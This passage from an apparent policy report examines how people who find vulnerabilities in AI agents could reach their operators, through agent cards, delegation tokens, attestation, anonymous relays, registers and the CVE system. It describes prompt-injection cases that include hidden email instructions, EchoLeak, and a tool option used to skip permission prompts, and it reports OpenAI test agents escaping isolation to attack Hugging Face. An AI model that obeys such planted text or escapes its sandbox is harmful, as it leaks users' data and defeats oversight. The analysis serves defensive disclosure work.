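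Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* requires every card in version 1 of the protocol to have a name, a description, a version number, the agent's skills and an address for sending it tasks. A card may also give the name and website of the agent's provider, but it has no field for a contact. A finder would have to search the provider's website for one, and the provider may not be the operator. The version number is for the agent itself, so a card could correctly list version 1.0.0 while the agent runs on a copy of OpenClaw that lacks an important fix.

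A2A does allow extensions, which add information to a card without changing the protocol. Framework maintainers could agree on an extension that lists a security contact and the framework's version. Other agents could ignore it, so nobody would have to wait for the whole industry to upgrade. This looks like the quickest way to add a security contact to agent cards, but it would help only with agents that publish a card. The email agent doesn't need to publish one, because people contact it by email.

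A false security contact on an agent's card could send reports of unfixed vulnerabilities to an attacker. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, calls an unsigned agent card "a suggestion". In an attack called shadowing, someone copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address to which other agents send their tasks. If the card listed a security contact, the attacker could change that too. A2A cards can be signed, but signing is optional, and the finder still has to know whose signature to expect.

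Operators may not want their contact details in a public file. A February draft by Jennings (2026) and a colleague at Cisco would let an agent reveal some parts of its card and hide others, including contact information. In the format the draft builds on, the issuer combines each hidden entry with a random number, computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the two and signs the hashes. To reveal an entry, the agent sends it with its random number. The recipient recomputes the hash, and if it matches the signed one, nobody has altered the entry. But the agent would have to decide who should see its security contact, and an attacker could pretend to be a finder.

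### Delegation tokens

When people let an agent use their calendar, the calendar service normally gives the agent a token, a string that allows limited access for a limited time. Many services do this with a standard called OAuth. According to the IETF's charter for OAuth, users do not have to share their passwords with the program, "or even their identity".

Tobin South and colleagues proposed an addition for agents that uses three tokens in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). One token would identify the user and another the agent. The third, the delegation token, would record that the user had authorised the agent to do certain things until a certain date. The service would check the signatures on all three before acting on the agent's request.

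For the email agent, the limits in such a token could matter more than the names. If the token allowed the agent to read mail but not forward it, the mailbox company could refuse to forward the private message even if the hidden text had made the model try to send it. The operator would still have to choose sensible limits, and a careless one might allow everything.

The OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, found in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) that existing standards work fairly well while an agent stays within one organisation, but less well when it moves between organisations or hands part of a task to another agent. The Foundation also warned against agents logging in as their users, because the service's records then don't show whether the agent or the person took an action. In February 2026, the US standards agency NIST published a concept paper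 for comment on applying identity standards to agents. The paper concentrates on agents that organisations use themselves, so it does not directly address a stranger's agent.

Of these systems, delegation tokens come closest to naming the operator, but they name it only to the service that accepts them. An outside finder should not see the tokens, since some work for anyone who has a copy. They also have no field for a security contact. The service knows which account the agent uses, so it could pass on a warning, but the finder would then depend on that company's policies, much as with a model provider.

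### Comparison with security.txt

Websites can already publish a contact for vulnerability reports in a security.txt file, which the IETF specified in 2022. The file has a fixed location on the site and must include the contact and an expiry date. The owner may add an encryption key and a link to a disclosure policy. An expiry date would be especially useful for agents, because people often set up an agent and then lose interest in it.

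| System | Whom it identifies | Who can see it | Security contact | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed web request | Whoever controls a web address, usually a company | The website that the agent visits | No | IETF working-group draft, already in some use |
| Companion file for signed requests | The agent's provider, if it gives a name | Anyone who has the file's address | Optional general contact | Draft not adopted by the group |
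| A2A agent card | The agent and, optionally, its provider | Usually anyone who knows the domain | No | Version 1 published |
| Delegation token | The user and the agent | The service that accepts the token | No | OAuth widely used; additions for agents proposed |
| security.txt | The owner of a website | Anyone | Required | Published specification |

If a signed request leads to a domain, the finder can look for a security.txt file there under existing standards. This works best when the operator has their own domain. If the domain belongs to a large AI company, the report will reach a security team that mainly handles faults in the company's own products.

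The email agent's address may be on a commercial mailbox company's domain. That company's security.txt file is for reporting vulnerabilities in the mailbox service, and the agent's operator cannot add a contact to it.

### How remote attestation works

A finder who cannot find out who runs an agent may still be able to tell whether it needs an update. Remote attestation lets one computer show another what software it is running. It uses a private key held in a security chip or a protected part of the processor, where the computer's owner cannot normally read it.

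The process begins with measurement. Before a program starts, the computer calculates the program's hash, which changes completely if anyone alters a single character. The chip then combines this hash with the value it already holds:

new value = hash(old value + hash of the next program)

Software can add to the value in this way but cannot set it to a chosen number, so the final value depends on every program that has started and on their order.

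Next, the computer requesting proof, called the verifier, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs that number together with the value it currently holds, so the verifier can check that the answer isn't a recording of an old one.

The verifier first checks that the chip's manufacturer vouches for the key and that the signature is valid. It then compares the signed value with the values expected for known versions of the software. If OpenClaw's maintainers published the expected hashes for each release, a verifier could distinguish an agent running version 2026.1.29, which fixed CVE-2026-25253, from one running an earlier release.

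None of this reveals the operator. The manufacturer vouches for the chip and usually doesn't know who bought the computer. If the chip always used the same key, though, different websites could use that key like a serial number to recognise the machine. Some systems avoid this with temporary keys, or with signatures that show only that a genuine chip produced them.

### What a version number would tell a finder

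Attestation is unnecessary if the operator has just forgotten to update the software. That operator has no reason to lie about the version, so an ordinary version number on the agent's card would reveal most outdated copies. Attestation is worth the extra trouble when somebody might gain from reporting a false version, for example an operator whose customers insist on up-to-date software.

Either kind of version claim would also help attackers, who could search for agents that lack a repair. Having the agent report its version only to an organisation that can warn the operator would be safer. When a framework's maintainers published an urgent update, that organisation could write to every operator who still needed it, and no finder would have to look for them.

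Version claims would not reveal the email agent's vulnerability if its software is current and the mistake is in its settings. The measurement can include the settings file, but nearly every operator's file is different, so the verifier would have no expected value to compare it with. A trusted part of the framework could instead report individual settings, such as whether the sandbox is on. An attestation from the operator's computer does not cover a model that runs on the provider's servers.

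A determined operator can sometimes cheat attestation. People with physical access to a computer have extracted signing keys from protected hardware, and someone who runs an agent at home has that access. A simpler method is to pass the verifier's random number to a second, up-to-date machine and return that machine's answer. To prevent this, the chip's signature should also cover the key the agent uses to sign its messages.

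### A relay that keeps the operator anonymous

Chan and colleagues point out in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that an agent can be linked to a legal person without making that person's name public. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and reveal it or use it when necessary, much as internet providers give subscribers' names to the police. To forward a security warning, the intermediary needs a working address for the operator but may not need the operator's legal name.

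Similar services exist for people. When a domain registrar hides the name of a domain's owner, it normally has to provide a form or an address that forwards messages to the owner. Apple lets people sign up for an app with a made-up email address and forwards the mail to their real one. A relay for agents could work like this:

1. While setting up the agent, the operator gives the issuer a phone number or an email address that the agent cannot read, and confirms it by answering a message.
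2. The issuer creates a pseudonym, a string that means nothing to outsiders. It signs a certificate containing the pseudonym, the agent's public key, an expiry date and the address of a reporting form.
3. The framework attaches the certificate to the agent's emails and web requests and signs each one with the agent's private key. A person who copies the certificate but lacks the private key cannot pass for the agent. The model has no part in this step, so hidden text in a message cannot talk it into leaving the certificate out.
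4. The finder checks both signatures and fills in the form.
5. The issuer looks up the pseudonym, warns the operator and tells the finder when a person has confirmed reading the message. The two can then discuss the details through the issuer.

A permanent pseudonym would let websites compare their records and track an agent across sites, as advertisers do with cookies. The issuer could prevent this by giving the agent a new pseudonym and a new signing key for each website or correspondent. It could make each pseudonym by encrypting the agent's account number together with a random number. Two websites would then see unrelated strings, but the issuer could decrypt both and see that two reports concerned the same agent.

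A model provider could run the relay from its customer records. An independent issuer would also cover agents that run on open-weight models, which no provider can trace. Framework maintainers are best placed to get people to sign up, because they can make signing up part of installation. Unlike a public register, a relay doesn't publish a list of agents.

### Careless and hostile operators

Nobody seems to have tried such a relay for agents, so the best evidence about careless operators comes from the trials with websites. If a relay delivered 90% of its reports and operators acted on about 40% of them, as website owners did in the 2016 trial by Stock and colleagues, 100 reports would lead to about 36 repairs, compared with roughly two in that trial. Nearly two-thirds of the agents would still be unrepaired, and even that estimate is probably optimistic, because people who sign up for security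 warnings tend to be more careful than those who don't.

Careless operators are also the most likely to skip the sign-up, so the framework should include it by default and let operators opt out. Contact details also go out of date, so the issuer could ask each operator to confirm them every few months and let the certificate expire if no one replies. A finder who saw an expired certificate would know not to wait for an answer and could try the hosting company.

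A hostile operator can refuse to join, or join with a disposable phone number to look respectable. The certificate shows only that the issuer has an address for somebody. If the agent appears to be attacking people, the finder should go to the hosting company or the police instead. If a criminal has stolen another agent's private key, the warning goes to the key's rightful owner. The warning is still worth sending, as with a stolen API key, because the owner can ask the issuer to cancel the certificate.

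### A dishonest issuer

The issuer would know which agents had unfixed vulnerabilities and how to reach their operators. It could sell that information, or take the operators' fees and never forward anything. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies. It often did not check the policies, and a 2009 study by Benjamin Edelman found that the websites it certified were significantly less trustworthy than those without a certificate. Perhaps the worst websites had the most to gain from being certified. A relay gives dishonest operators less reason to join, as long as nobody treats its certificate as a mark of quality.

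Encrypting the details with the operator's key would stop the issuer from reading them, unless the issuer supplied the key and substituted its own. A hijacked agent could also hand out an attacker's key. The certificate and the agent's signed messages should therefore both contain the key, and the finder should stop if the two keys differ. An attacker would then have to control both the issuer and the agent to read the details. However, the issuer could no longer remove spam or harmful links from the encrypted part.

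An outside auditor could test whether the issuer forwards warnings by registering a few agents under ordinary names, reporting them and counting how many warnings arrive. The test is cheap and does not require access to the issuer's records. It would not protect those records from thieves, who have a strong reason to want them. The 2026 attack on DIVD, the Dutch group that warns owners of vulnerable systems, shows that such organisations are targets. The issuer should keep as little data as possible and delete each report soon after the case ends. A court could still order the issuer to reveal an operator, so the relay protects operators much better from curious strangers than from governments.

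### A flood of false reports

AI models can write convincing but false vulnerability reports in seconds, and people who receive many of them may stop reading new reports. Chan and colleagues say any incident-reporting system for agents will need to filter out false reports. They suggest the system could require reporters to prove their identity, or at least that they are real people.

Requiring proof of identity would reduce abuse but also deter some honest finders. Someone who has tested a stranger's agent without permission may fear a lawsuit and prefer to stay anonymous. Requiring proof that the reporter is a person would exclude the automated systems that now find many vulnerabilities, unless a human submitted their reports.

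The relay could use the agent's own signatures as a first filter. The issuer would accept a report only if it came with a recent message signed by the agent, and would allow each correspondent one report a day. This would keep out people who had never had contact with the agent, but anybody could still write to the email agent from several accounts and collect a signed reply each time. The filter would also exclude a finder who discovered the agent in a scan and never exchanged a message with it, so the issuer would need a slower route for such reports, with a human check.

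The issuer could combine several reports about the same problem into one message to the operator. It could also give priority to finders whose earlier reports were accurate, as long as it still looked at reports from newcomers, since the first person to notice a serious weakness may never have reported anything before.

Criminals will probably also bypass the relay and send operators fake warnings in its name. The relay should therefore never include links or ask for passwords in its warnings. It can instead tell operators to open the framework's own control page and read the full message there, where the agent has no permission to read it.

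## Would a register of agents help?

A relay can forward a warning only if the agent carries the relay's certificate. A register is a list that somebody else maintains, so a finder could in principle look an agent up even if the agent discloses nothing. Several registers of agents and their tools already exist, but most are meant to help people find software and don't hold a contact for security warnings. Some governments also want operators to register. Experience with domain names and aircraft suggests that many of those entries would be out of date, and even a good register would probably lead to repairs on only a minority of vulnerable agents.

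### What existing registers list

Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect a model to tools such as a mailbox or a database. The program that offers the tool is called an MCP server. According to the MCP documentation, the official MCP Registry lists public servers and is backed by Anthropic, GitHub, Microsoft and the directory company PulseMCP. An MCP working group runs the registry, moderates its entries and lets users flag bad ones.

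Publishers have to show that they control the GitHub account or web domain in their server's name. This stops a stranger from publishing under Amazon's name, but not under a very similar one. SafeDep's *The State of MCP Registries* reports that such lookalikes are still a problem. The software vendor QVeris noted in August 2026 that the registry was still a preview and did not certify that servers were secure.

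SafeDep found only 1,691 distinct software packages among a far larger number of entries, because some publishers' systems automatically resubmit the same server. Dominion Observatory's *The State of MCP* (2026) combined the major registries, removed duplicates and counted 22,561 servers on 4 June. About 36% had no clear category, so it is often hard to tell from an entry what a server does.

If the fault is in the email agent's mailbox tool, an entry in the MCP Registry could lead the finder to the tool's maker. It would not help the finder reach the operator, because the registry does not record who has installed each tool.

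Other registers list agents by name. Security researchers proposed the Agent Name Service in 2025, and the domain company GoDaddy runs a version of it. Each agent's name includes a version number and its owner's domain, and GoDaddy checks that the applicant controls the domain. A finder who knows the name can therefore look for a security.txt file on that domain.

Companies also keep private directories of their own agents. Amazon sells a service for this, AWS Agent Registry, which lets a customer's staff approve each entry. AiSeek's *AWS Agent Registry launches in GovCloud US‑West* (2026) reports that Amazon opened it to public-sector customers in that region on 6 November. Outsiders can't see these directories, but if a finder contacts a hospital about an agent, a directory could help the hospital's security team find out which employee runs it.

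ERC-8004 is a standard for registering agents on the Ethereum blockchain, a public database that no single company controls. It went into use there in January 2026. Anyone who pays the transaction fee can add an agent, and the owner may be identified only by a cryptocurrency wallet address. Each entry links to a file that can include an email address, though that address may belong to the agent rather than its owner.

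| Register | Who runs it | Size | Check on entry | Contact for warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP Registry | A working group | 1,691 distinct packages when SafeDep counted | Control of a GitHub account or domain | No dedicated field |
| Agent Name Service | GoDaddy, for its version | No reliable figure | Control of a domain | Only through the domain |
| AWS Agent Registry | Each customer, on Amazon's service | Differs by customer | The customer's own approval | Internal only |
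| ERC-8004 | Nobody in particular | Reportedly tens of thousands of entries | None beyond the fee | Optional, and possibly the agent's own address |

### Proposals to register operators

According to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), a proposal in Estonia would let a person register an "agent code", and the authorities could check a shared register to see on whose behalf the agent was acting. Liina Vahtras, the economy and industry minister, says agents need state regulation because people give them their credit card details and bank account access. Vahtras (2026) had already argued for a registration framework in September, in *Before we power businesses with AI agents*.

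The government first planned to let companies register too, and to let each person register several agents. It has since narrowed the plan to one agent per individual, and will see how that works before going further. Experts warned that the register could create security risks and fail to meet its goals. The narrower plan is a sensible way to run a trial, but it leaves out companies and any agent beyond a person's first. Because the plan gives the authorities the power to look up a code, a finder would also need them to pass on the warning.

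In the United States, Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on 21 July 2026. The bill is mainly meant to increase competition by requiring large online platforms to let customers use agents from other companies. Under a June discussion draft, the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), whoever provides such an agent "shall register with the Commission", meaning the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), before the agent uses a platform's special interface. People who run an agent only for themselves would also have to register, though the FTC could let them do so by vouching for themselves. The FTC or an approved certification body would evaluate each registration within 180 days.

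*AI AGENT Act* (2026), a one-page summary from Warner's office, describes a registry of "trusted, secure AI agents", but the draft itself registers the agents' providers and does not specify what contact details they must give. The draft tells the FTC to set up a complaints procedure, but only for users, large platforms and agents, so an outside researcher who found a vulnerable agent might not be entitled to use it.

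The rule covers platforms with more than 50 million American customers, which could include the company that hosts the email agent's mailbox. But the agent might never use the special interface. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, points out that the bill does not address agents that control a person's browser and act as that person. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, warns public services that they may be unable to tell such agents from ordinary customers.

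The law professor Ellen Goodman raises a different objection in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (2026). She argues that the registration requirement may assume a more independent FTC than now exists, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2026 that the president may fire the heads of independent agencies. A president could, for example, press the agency to deregister a company for political reasons. When Davis Wright Tremaine wrote in July, the bill was before the Senate commerce committee.

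A second American bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would have organisations list the agents on their own networks. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the bill's call for a "continuous, machine-readable inventory of all AI agents". Congressman Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, introduced it with the Republican Mike Lawler on 9 September, according to his office's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026). NIST would write the standards, and federal agencies and their contractors would have to apply them.

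The bill's supporters include GoDaddy and the network company Infoblox, which could both benefit if agencies adopted a standard based on domain names. The inventories could still help security teams at organisations like those where Bitsight found OpenClaw instances, but they would not help with an agent on a private person's rented server.

The breach in Axios' headline also shows that a register alone can't identify the operator behind an attack. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an environment that was supposed to be isolated and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI reported five days later that its agents were responsible. Even if OpenAI had been on a register, Hugging Face would still have needed some way to connect the attack to OpenAI's entry.

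On 8 May 2026, three Chinese government bodies issued guidelines on AI agents, which Geopolitechs translates in *China's first policy framework for AI agents*. The guidelines call on officials to "explore the creation of agent registration platforms", with information about each agent's developer, deployment and certifications. For sensitive sectors, they provide for compulsory filing, testing and product recalls. Agents for everyday office work would mostly rely on self-assessment and industry rules, so the email agent would probably face these lighter requirements. The guidelines don't create a register themselves, and a record of the developer would not necessarily identify the operator.

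### Domain names, aircraft and drones

Until 2018, anyone could look up the name, address, email and telephone number of most domain owners in a public system called WHOIS. A 2010 study of 1,419 domains, commissioned by ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names, found that only 23% of the records met its strictest test of accuracy. But when ICANN tested records in 2018, about 98% had at least one email address or telephone number that appeared to work. So an inaccurate record can still be good enough to deliver a message.

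Even so, Stock and colleagues used domain contacts among other channels in 2016, and few of their reports reached anyone. The public addresses also attracted spam, so owners had a reason to give false details or ignore their messages.

When European privacy law took effect in May 2018, ICANN let domain companies remove most personal details from the public records. Interisle Consulting Group estimated in 2021 that the records did not identify the owners of 86.5% of domains, up from 24% before the change. Many of those owners were companies, which the law does not protect. A new register of agents should keep names private from the start, as a relay does.

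Aircraft records went out of date even though owners were legally required to keep them current. In 2010 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said that about a third of its 357,000 aircraft records were unreliable because owners had moved, sold the aircraft or scrapped it without telling the agency. It began to cancel registrations that owners did not renew every three years, and later extended the period to seven. A register of agents would need a much shorter renewal period because people can set up an agent in an afternoon and abandon it a week later.

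The FAA began registering hobbyists' drones in December 2015. More than 600,000 people had signed up by the end of 2016, when the agency estimated there were 1.1 million hobby drones. These figures don't give a compliance rate, because one registration covers all of a hobbyist's drones. A court struck down the registration rule for hobbyists in May 2017, and Congress restored it that December.

A drone has to display its registration number, so a bystander who finds one can report the number without learning the owner's name. An agent would need an identifier that people could report in the same way. Chan and colleagues make a similar comparison with car licence plates. The person who found the email agent's vulnerability has only an email address, and cannot search a register by that address unless the operator entered it.

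### How a recall would work

The FAA sends safety orders to the registered owners of affected aircraft models, and a register of agents could do something similar with a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a piece of software. It would work like this:

1. When someone installs an agent, the framework sends the register a list of its components with their exact versions. The operator adds a contact address that the agent cannot read.
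2. The framework sends a new list after every update.
3. When maintainers fix a vulnerability, they publish the range of affected versions. For CVE-2026-25253, that would be every OpenClaw release before 2026.1.29.
4. The register compares this range with its entries and sends a notice to the operator of every match.
5. Once the framework reports a repaired version, the register stops sending notices for that agent.

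The last step would also produce figures that distinguish repaired agents from those that had disappeared, which Shadowserver's daily totals cannot do.

A register's usefulness depends on whether it records exact software versions. A registry on the City of San Francisco's website lists the version of a collection of Amazon's MCP servers as "latest". That is convenient for someone installing the software, but nobody could tell from it whether a copy from March has a vulnerability that Amazon fixed in May.

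An entry could also record which model the agent uses, so that operators could be told when a weakness is found in that model. But these notices, like any check of version numbers, would miss the email agent's carelessly set permissions. To catch that kind of problem, entries would also have to record each agent's settings, and an attacker could use that information.

### How many agents would a recall repair?

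Suppose a new vulnerability affects 10,000 running instances. The number of repairs that a register brings about is roughly:

repairs = 10,000 × coverage × correct versions × delivery × response

Coverage is the share of vulnerable instances that are in the register. Some of those have the correct version on file. Delivery is the share of the resulting notices that a person reads, and response is the share of those readers who then make the repair. The 40% response rate again comes from the 2016 trial by Stock and colleagues. The other figures are illustrative assumptions.

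| Type of register | Coverage | Correct versions | Delivery | Response | Repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators sign up on a website | 10% | 60% | 60% | 40% | 144 |
| The law requires registration, with yearly updates | 70% | 50% | 70% | 40% | 980 |
| Sign-up is part of installation, with automatic updates to the entry | 60% | 95% | 80% | 40% | 1,824 |

On these assumptions, the compulsory register covers more agents than the one built into the framework but leads to only about half as many repairs, because its entries are older. Lawmakers who want recalls to work should therefore care as much about keeping entries current as about who has to register.

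In the best of the three cases, more than 8,000 instances would still have to be repaired some other way. Complete coverage would raise the total from 1,824 to 3,040, while doubling the response rate to 80% would raise the total to 3,648. That response rate might be possible if the notice let the operator install the update with one click. If the framework updated itself automatically, most operators would not need a notice at all.

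The real figures could easily be lower. Some of the people who responded to Stock and colleagues would have made the repair anyway. Careless operators are also less likely to register and more likely to run old software, so a register that covers 60% of all agents may cover a much smaller share of the vulnerable ones. If it covered only 30% of those, the figure in the last row would fall to 912 repairs.

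### The list as a target

A register that matches vulnerable software to reachable people would also be useful to attackers. Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, had a database that linked each agent to an owner and, in many cases, to a private email address, although the site was not built for security warnings. In January 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could read and change the database.

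Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the researchers found a database key in the code that Moltbook sends to every visitor's browser. Such a key is normally safe to publish because separate rules limit which records each visitor can see, but Moltbook had not turned those rules on. The exposed data included 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million tokens that would have let an attacker take over any agent's account. Some of the agents' private messages contained working credentials for other services, including OpenAI keys.

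The researchers could also edit existing posts. An attacker could have put hidden instructions in posts that thousands of agents were reading, without first finding any of those agents. Wiz does not report that anyone did. The company contacted Moltbook's maintainer through X at 21:48 UTC on 31 January, and the last of several repairs was in place just over three hours later. Jamieson O'Reilly, who had found the exposed OpenClaw control panels, independently discovered the same problem.

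The data also showed that the number of entries in a register can be a poor measure of how many agents or operators there are. About 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. Anyone could add millions more with a short script, and Moltbook did not check whether an "agent" was an AI system or a person. A finder with lawful access to the list of owners could have used it to warn a great many operators at once, but a thief could have used it to send them all a convincing fake warning.

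Moltbook made a basic mistake, and a government register would presumably be better protected. But it would also be a more valuable target if it recorded software versions. Attackers can already scan for exposed instances, so a stolen register would help them most with agents that scans miss. Registering would therefore create a new risk for the operators of those agents.

For vulnerabilities in shared software, a signed list of vulnerable versions could do much the same job as a register, more safely. Maintainers would publish the list, and each framework could download it every day, check it against the software on its own machine and warn the operator on the control page. No central database would hold operators' addresses or versions, so there would be none to steal or keep up to date. Programmers already use tools that check their projects against public advisories in this way. The warnings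 would not reach operators who run old copies without the feature or who never open the control page.

This would not help a finder who has discovered a problem with one particular agent, such as the email agent's permission to forward mail. To help that finder, a register needs only an agent identifier and a confirmed address for the operator. It would not have to list the agent's software.

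## Do flaws in model behaviour belong in the CVE system?

Operators can benefit from CVE without registering anywhere, because each record lists a product and its affected versions, which anyone can compare with what they have installed. CVE held about 327,000 records by April 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). Some newer records concern agents that an attacker can hijack with hidden text. These records usually list an application, framework or tool as the product, and people disagree about whether a model's own behaviour should ever qualify for a record.

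### What the rules cover

CISA pays for the CVE Program, and the non-profit MITRE runs it. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign the identifiers, each within an agreed scope. There were 502 CNAs at the end of March 2026. Many are companies that cover their own products, and others are security firms, coordinators or open-source foundations.

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also covers "a set of conditions or behaviors" that lets someone violate a security policy, even an unwritten one. The email agent's leak harms confidentiality because a stranger obtains private messages, but it is harder to say which product has the weakness.

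A CVE record must identify at least one product, for example by its supplier, name and version. CNAs should not assign identifiers for products that were never publicly available, so an agent someone wrote for private use would not qualify. OpenClaw would qualify, and a commercial model could too, since it has a supplier, a name and usually a version.

Most commercial models run only on the provider's servers, and the CVE Program's older *CVE Counting Rules* did not allow CVE identifiers for online services under the vendor's full control. New rules removed this restriction in May 2024. Notes from a CVE Program (2024) workshop that October summarise the change as "Open season on cloud! And AI! Anything!" CNAs may no longer refuse a request only because the technology is a cloud service or AI. If all known affected products exist only as hosted services, the CNA must add a tag to indicate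 this.

The rules are narrower for settings. CNAs should treat an insecure default as a vulnerability, particularly if an attacker can exploit it directly or users would not expect it. They may make an exception for a default that is widely known and consistently well documented. OpenClaw documents that its sandbox is off by default, so a CNA could decide that case either way. If the email agent's operator changed a safe default to let it forward mail without approval, CNAs should not normally count that as a vulnerability.

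This leaves out many badly configured agents. The CVE Board, which governs the programme, has discussed the wider problem. Attackers increasingly use configuration weaknesses once they have broken into a system, and the industry has no way to identify and announce these weaknesses on the scale that CVE does for software flaws.

### Who decides when the supplier refuses

A finder must first ask the CNA with the most suitable scope, which is often the product's own supplier. If that CNA refuses, the next step depends on whether the vulnerability is already public.

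If a suspected vulnerability is public, and the CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) refuses to assign an identifier or does not answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation called a root must decide whether there is a vulnerability. If the root decides that there is, it must direct another CNA to assign the identifier within 72 hours of learning about the refusal. The other CNA is often a CNA of last resort, which handles products that no other CNA covers.

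If the flaw is still private and the CNA says it isn't a vulnerability, the finder has to use the programme's dispute process. If the CNA agrees that it is a vulnerability but declines to assign an identifier, the finder can ask a CNA of last resort.

A finder who publishes therefore gets a faster review than one who keeps quiet, which creates an awkward incentive to publish when thousands of operators still run the vulnerable software.

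### Who learns about a flaw from a CVE record

A CNA that is not the supplier should make a reasonable effort to notify the supplier before assigning an identifier. To save time, CNAs of last resort may skip this step when the supplier is not a CNA. Nobody has to notify the operators, and the CNA would rarely know who they are.

Operators learn about CVE records mostly through software. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) describes how this works. A scanning program identifies which version of, say, the Apache web server is on a machine and lists the CVE identifiers for that version. The organisation's security team then decides what to update. When American federal agencies have to patch all "known" vulnerabilities, they usually take this to mean those in the National Vulnerability Database, which accepts only vulnerabilities with a CVE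 identifier.

A hospital with a scanner could learn about a vulnerable copy of OpenClaw this way, even if an employee had installed it without telling anyone. Someone who rents one server and doesn't follow security news would not hear about it. CVE-2026-25253 had an identifier and a fix, but thousands of operators were still running older versions when the vulnerability became public.

A scanner can also miss a product if the record misspells the vendor's name. Context7 is a service that gives coding agents up-to-date documentation. It had a flaw that let an attacker plant instructions in it, which could make an agent steal passwords and delete files on a programmer's machine. The record for this flaw, CVE-2026-75130, gives the vendor's name as "Uptash" instead of "Upstash", so a tool that searches by vendor might not find it. The record appeared on 18 August 2026, more than five months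 after the flaw became public on 5 March.

Inconsistent names came up at a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held on 30 July. Aubrey Olandt of the software company Red Hat said that weak product data means people have to check by hand whether a vulnerability affects them. Participants also pointed out that many open-source developers never deal with the CVE Program directly.

### What existing records blame

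EchoLeak, which researchers at Aim Security made public in June 2025, was very similar to the attack on the email agent. The attacker sent an email with hidden instructions to someone who used Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read its user's mail and files. When the user later asked a question, Copilot could retrieve that email, follow the instructions and leak private data through a web address that the user's browser loaded without a click. Microsoft fixed the problem on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The record, CVE-2025-32711, names Copilot as the product, not the language model it used.

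GitLab, whose software many companies run on their own servers, has published several records of this kind. CVE-2024-3303 covers a prompt injection that could reveal the contents of a private issue, an entry in a project's list of tasks and bugs. GitLab fixed it in February 2025. In October 2026 it published CVE-2026-96893 for a flaw that a GitLab employee had found. Someone with an account could insert text into an AI agent's instructions and cause commands to run in another user's name. Both records list the GitLab versions that need an update, so administrators can check whether theirs is one of them.

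CVE-2026-78379, from August 2026, concerns Strands Agents Tools, a set of tools Amazon publishes for building agents. One tool runs Python code on the agent's computer and normally asks a person for permission first. Another, called batch, passes options from the model to other tools. An attacker could write a prompt that made the model use batch to pass the option "non_interactive_mode", and the code then ran without anyone's permission. Amazon rated the flaw 9.2 out of 10 and repaired it in version 0.8.5. The repair presumably blocks that option, but a model that reads the same prompt may still try to use it.

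MoviePilot, a program for managing film collections, had a similar weakness. Text on a web page or in a download's description could cause the model to run commands and mark them as already confirmed. The security company VulnCheck assigned CVE-2026-77931 in October 2026. The record lists every version up to 3.1.5 as affected and does not name a fixed one. Many of the program's users probably run it at home and have no vulnerability scanner.

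The closest thing to a record of a model's own behaviour, CVE-2019-8760, is older than any of these. Apple published it in 2019 because a three-dimensional copy of a person's face could unlock their phone. Spring and colleagues note that Apple said it fixed the problem by improving Face ID's machine-learning models, but the record named the software that contained the models.

| Record | Product named | What the supplier changed | Model's behaviour recorded as the fault? |
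|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2019-8760 | Apple's Face ID software | The machine-learning models | In effect, yes |
| CVE-2024-3303 | GitLab | GitLab's software | No |
| CVE-2025-32711 (EchoLeak) | Microsoft 365 Copilot | The hosted service | No |
| CVE-2026-78379 | Amazon Strands Agents Tools | The tools | No |
| CVE-2026-77931 | MoviePilot | No repair listed | No |

### A category for prompt injection

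Each CVE record describes one vulnerability. A companion list, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), describes the general kinds of mistake that cause vulnerabilities, and CNAs use it to label their records. Prompt injection has its own category, CWE-1427. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page in a public vulnerability database, lists 19 CVE records with this label, including the Amazon and MoviePilot records and GitLab's from October 2026. The number of prompt injections in CVE is probably higher, because a CNA can instead choose a broader category such as command injection.

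Under CWE-1427, the flaw is in the product that builds the prompt: it combines outside text with the developer's instructions in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish them. This implies that a better-built prompt would solve the problem, but David C doubts that it would. The category is still useful because a developer who sees the label knows to check what the agent can do after reading outside text.

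### How many CVE records concern AI

Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used AI agents to sort about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025. In this actor-critic design, one component proposes an answer and another criticises it. The system placed each record in one of three groups: unrelated to AI, ordinary vulnerabilities in the software AI depends on, or attacks on AI itself. It then matched the attacks on AI to a NIST list of attack types.

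| Group | Share of records | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vulnerabilities in AI software | 1.05% | 1,340 |
| Attacks on AI itself | 0.52% | 670 |
| All AI-related records | 1.57% | 2,010 |

Records of attacks on AI became more common from 2024, though some of NIST's attack types hardly appear in them. Maugeri recommends more research on those types and more detailed CVE records.

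The smaller percentages depend heavily on the system's accuracy. If it wrongly labelled 0.5% of the records as attacks on AI, that would add about 640 false cases, nearly as many as it found in total. The finding that ordinary software faults outnumber attacks on AI by about two to one also partly reflects what CNAs accept. If CNAs turn down reports about jailbreaks, a search of CVE will find few jailbreaks, however common they are.

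### The case against identifiers for models

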